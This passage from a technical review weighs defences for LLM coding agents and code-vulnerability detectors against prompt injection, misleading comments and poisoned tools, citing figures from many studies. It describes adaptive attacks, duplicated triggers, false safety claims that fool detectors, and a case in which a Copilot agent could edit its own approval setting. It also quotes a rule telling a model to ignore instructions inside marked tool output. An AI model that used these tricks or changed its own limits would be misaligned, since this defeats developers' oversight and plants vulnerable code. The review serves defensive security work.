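On three commercial models, this cleaning reduced attack success from 18–27 percent to 6–8 percent. On harmless code, the pass rate for a set of short Python exercises fell by 6.2 points, and exact matches on RepoBench, which tests completion in whole projects, fell from 100 to 67.3 percent. No model completes every line correctly, so the starting score of 100 suggests that the comparison was with the uncleaned version. If so, the drop measures how much the cleaning changed and doesn't show how often it did damage.

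Attackers who know the method can weaken it by putting copies of one trigger in several places. This lowered a detection score from 0.82 to 0.62, because neutralizing one copy leaves the others active. Cheng and colleagues also don't fully cover long-running agents or triggers spread over many files.

### Replacing names

Cloudflare also recommends replacing names with neutral ones such as `variable1`. This removes misleading names and should also stop the innocent-looking renames in XOXO, which depend on a particular word. However, it also removes the useful information in names. In CodeCrash, neutral names alone lowered models' accuracy in predicting the output of human-written programs by 8.2 points. An agent's program would also have to restore the original names before saving the file.

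Replacing only some of the names in a file can make attacks through names more successful. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* tested a defence that makes five versions of each file, changes up to two randomly chosen names in each, and takes the majority verdict. The success rate of attacks through names rose from 43 to 90 percent. Two random changes will often miss the attacker's name, which may explain why the defence didn't stop these attacks but not why they succeeded more often. The success rate of attacks through comments fell from 42 to 0.2 percent, although the defence left comments unchanged. Those attacks apparently depended on the exact wording of the surrounding code.

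### Filtering claims that the code can't confirm

Wu and Nita-Rotaru decided against removing all comments because earlier work had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. Instead, they used a separate language model to identify comments that couldn't be confirmed from the visible code, and deleted only those. This targets false safety claims about audits, callers or outside filters. With this defence in place, the strongest comments from their adaptive attack had success rates of 0.4 to 2.8 percent against four vulnerability detectors.

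The attacker wrote those comments to persuade the detectors, not the filter. A filter that is itself a language model could also be targeted, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better. The filter would also delete honest comments, because it can't tell from one function whether a claim such as "every caller checks this value" is true.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the program running the model puts « and » around every tool response, and the system prompt tells the model that tool output will appear between these marks and that it must not follow instructions inside them. Another version re-encodes the outside text. Spotlighting needs no training and adds few tokens.

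Hines and colleagues introduced spotlighting in 2024 and, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), used it to cut attack success from over 50 percent to below 2 percent in their tests, though they warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found success rates as low as 1 percent with fixed attacks, but above 95 percent once a search program could adapt them.

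*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested spotlighting on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. In banking, the hardest group of tasks, spotlighting lowered attack success only from 85 to 69 percent. Users had asked the agent to make payments according to a document, so an attacker could succeed by changing its data without adding an instruction. A developer who asks an agent to follow a project's notes is in a similar position, although neither *CounterSteer* nor *The Attacker Moves Second* tested spotlighting on coding tasks.

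*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that marks alone guarantee nothing. Let m be a marking function that never gives two different texts the same marked form. Then for every model M there is another possible model M′ such that

M′(m(u)) = M(u)

for any outside text u. M′ reacts to the marked text exactly as M reacts to the unmarked text. Spotlighting therefore protects only if the model has learned to respect the marks, and nobody can establish that by inspecting the program that adds them.

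Deciding what to mark is also hard in coding. An agent receives the developer's own file as tool output, so an agent following the method as described would disregard her note not to edit a function. But under OpenAI's rules, a model should respect relevant comments. If the program leaves her files unmarked, any forum snippet she pasted into them is unmarked too.

The marks can't help with text that an agent is meant to take instructions from. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, notes that separating data from instructions can protect against text in files and web pages, but not against a poisoned rule file or tool description. A docstring might therefore be marked when the agent reads it in a file, but not when a server sends it as a tool's description.

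Spotlighting targets planted instructions. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting gives no signal when the planted text resembles ordinary content, as false safety claims and misleading descriptions usually do. The marks it adds might disrupt a trigger string that an attacker found by searching without them, but the attacker could repeat the search with the marks in place.

### Training models to rank instructions

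Developers can train a model to respect the boundary. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks each source. The model trains on examples where a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one, and learns to follow the higher.

StruQ puts the user's request and the outside data in separate channels. Special markers show where each channel begins, and the program removes any such markers from the data so that nobody can forge them. The model trains on data with planted instructions and learns to answer only the request.

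SecAlign trains on pairs of answers. One answer, y₊, does only what the user asked, and the other, y₋, obeys the planted instruction. Training raises the ratio

π(y₊ | D ∪ U) / π(y₋ | D ∪ U)

so the model learns which answer to prefer as well as which one to produce. Thornton cites an original result in which SecAlign reduced attack success to about zero without making the model less useful.

SecAlign did much worse in a test on code. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that attacks on the code task of BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, succeeded 82 percent of the time against SecAlign and 83 percent against an undefended model. Like *CounterSteer*, the paper promotes a competing defence, so an independent test would be useful. But the result shows that training a model to resist some planted instructions may not protect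 it against others.

Thornton suggests that this kind of training may explain why the most capable models resisted adversarial comments. The three open models in the same experiment, including one with 16 billion parameters, also showed no overall drop, so other explanations are at least as plausible.

Only someone who can change a model's weights can train it this way, so a team that rents a commercial model depends on the vendor to do it. Too much of this training may also make the model ignore notes the developer wants it to follow.

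Another defence is to train a model to write secure code, but comments can undermine this too. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reversed the security advice in comments given to two models with such training. For example, they changed a request for input checks to a request for none. The share of code that a scanner rated secure fell by 13 percentage points for one model and 8 for the other. Both models were small and old by 2026.

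### Why ranking doesn't decide what is true

Even a perfect ranking of instructions doesn't help a model judge a false safety claim, such as the claim that the finance team tested the discount function, because the claim contains no instruction. The model still has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes the same gap in detectors. One detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a known instruction along with the text being checked. If the model doesn't carry out the instruction, the text has probably hijacked it. A false claim doesn't stop the model from carrying out the instruction, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it.

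A user can tell the model to distrust comments. Thornton tested this with the five commercial models. Under plain instructions, there were 14 cases in which a model missed a flaw when adversarial comments were present but found it without them. With a warning to treat comments as untrusted, there were 4. Some of the 14 were probably due to chance, since there were also 13 cases in which a model found a flaw only when the comments were present.

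Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested similar instructions against an attacker who could rewrite each comment up to five times. The table shows how often the attacker made a detector withdraw a correct finding.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| The same, with the code analysed first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
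| Separate first analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

The instruction about untrusted comments substantially helped only Vul-RAG. The detectors often cited it but then accepted the comment anyway. OpenVul and VulTrial, for instance, later repeated the comment's claim as fact.

Analysing the code separately without its comments worked better, but only when the detector kept to that analysis. In VulTrial, several models debate, and the later ones could overturn the first analysis. This defence requires an extra model call. The benchmark contains only vulnerable code, so the 0 percent for VulnLLM-R doesn't show whether false alarms also increased.

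### Static analysis beside the model

Comments don't influence a static analysis tool. Thornton's best-performing defence runs one on the code first, then gives the model its findings to verify, such as a possible SQL injection on line 15. The models then found 96.9 percent of the flaws overall and caught 27 of the 57 (47 percent) they had missed earlier. The defence still needs only one model call per file.

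The test was ideal for this defence because Thornton had confirmed in advance that static analysis could detect every flaw, so a model that merely repeated the tool's findings would have scored well. In a real project, some findings are false alarms and some flaws produce no finding. False reassurance is also dangerous. In Liu and Gao's experiment with forged tool notes, models found fewer flaws when they were given a false note that a check was present.

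A team that uses static analysis to guard against planted comments should run it with directives such as `noqa` disabled, because they can suppress the tool's warnings.

### Screening generated code

A screen examines the finished code and blocks what it recognizes as vulnerable, regardless of whether a planted instruction, a false claim or a trigger string caused the weakness. Munir and colleagues tested three screens on the vulnerable completions from their ten models. A screen that catches a share r of these completions lets through 1,000 · (1 − r) out of every 1,000.

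| Screen | Caught | Passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 786 |
| Taint analysis, which traces user input | 32.1% | 679 |
| Phi-3 as a judge | 71.0% | 290 |
| All three | 78.4% | 216 |

If the three screens made their mistakes independently, about 155 completions would pass all of them (1,000 × 0.786 × 0.679 × 0.290). The actual number is 216 because the screens tend to miss the same code. A team that already uses the model judge would catch 74 more completions by adding both analysis tools.

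The three screens were also among the five detectors that decided which completions counted as vulnerable, which favours the screens slightly. When Munir and colleagues excluded the screen being tested from that decision, 255 completions passed all three screens. Neither count includes weaknesses that every detector missed.

Screening also interrupts some legitimate work. Together, all five detectors flagged 1.7 to 5.1 percent of the completions for ordinary tasks, so the three screens would stop no more than about one in twenty at the same severity threshold. The share would be higher in security-sensitive projects. A model judge requires an extra call for each completion, and a false comment in the generated code might mislead it.

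Code can also pass a scanner without working. Tessa and colleagues examined the output of three methods for secure code generation. The scanner CodeQL rated 65 to 99 percent of it secure, but in tests that ran the code, only 3 to 13 percent was both secure and functional. Between 37 and 60 percent didn't work at all, and broken code can pass a scanner because the risky part is missing. Screens for security flaws would also miss the error in the discount example, where a misleading comment makes a model pass 20 instead of 0.2, but an ordinary test of the price would catch it.

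### Permission limits, sandboxes and approval

A permission limit is a rule in the program around the model, so it applies however injected text influences the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which a malicious email makes an agent request a certain tool. The email influences the model in the same way whatever the user's settings are, but the program allows the call only if those settings grant the tool.

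Let q be the probability that planted text diverts one of an agent's requests, A the set of actions the program permits, and L(a) the loss from action a. The expected loss from that request is then at most

q · max L(a), for a in A

Cleaning, marking and training reduce q, while permission limits remove the worst actions from A. Suppose q is 2 percent and the worst permitted action, such as publishing the developer's login keys, would cause 10,000 minutes of work. The expected loss is then at most 200 minutes. If the agent has no access to the keys and the worst remaining action would cause 60 minutes of work, the maximum expected loss falls to 1.2 minutes. Even if an attacker keeps rewriting the text until q reaches 100 percent, that maximum rises to 60 minutes.

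A sandbox enforces many limits at once by running the agent in a closed environment with its own copy of the project, none of the developer's keys, and usually little or no internet access. Planted text might still make the agent delete every file in the sandbox, but the original project would survive. Cutting off the network also stops the agent from installing packages or looking up documentation. A team can allow selected sites, but the agent could send data out through any that accept uploads.

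The agent must not be able to change its own limits. In the Copilot attack described earlier, the agent could edit the setting that required approval. Such settings should be stored outside the folders it can write to.

Sandboxing and permission limits don't keep weaknesses out of the code, because the agent has permission to write it. An unsafe database query leaves the sandbox with the rest of the work when someone accepts the pull request. Permission limits therefore do little for code completion, where the tool only suggests text, and a team still needs screening and review.

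Human approval covers actions that are sometimes necessary but too dangerous to permit in advance. The person has to see and read the whole request, but Cursor's dialog didn't show all of it in the tool-poisoning test. If an agent makes 50 requests and she spends ten seconds on each, approval takes more than eight minutes, and she may soon stop reading. A second model can approve routine requests for her, but *Takedown* warns that carefully written input can deceive that model too.

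Approval requests take up the user's attention, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that nobody can reverse. Git can restore an earlier version of a file after a bad edit, so the agent can make most edits without asking. Sending a private key to a stranger can't be undone, so the agent should ask first.
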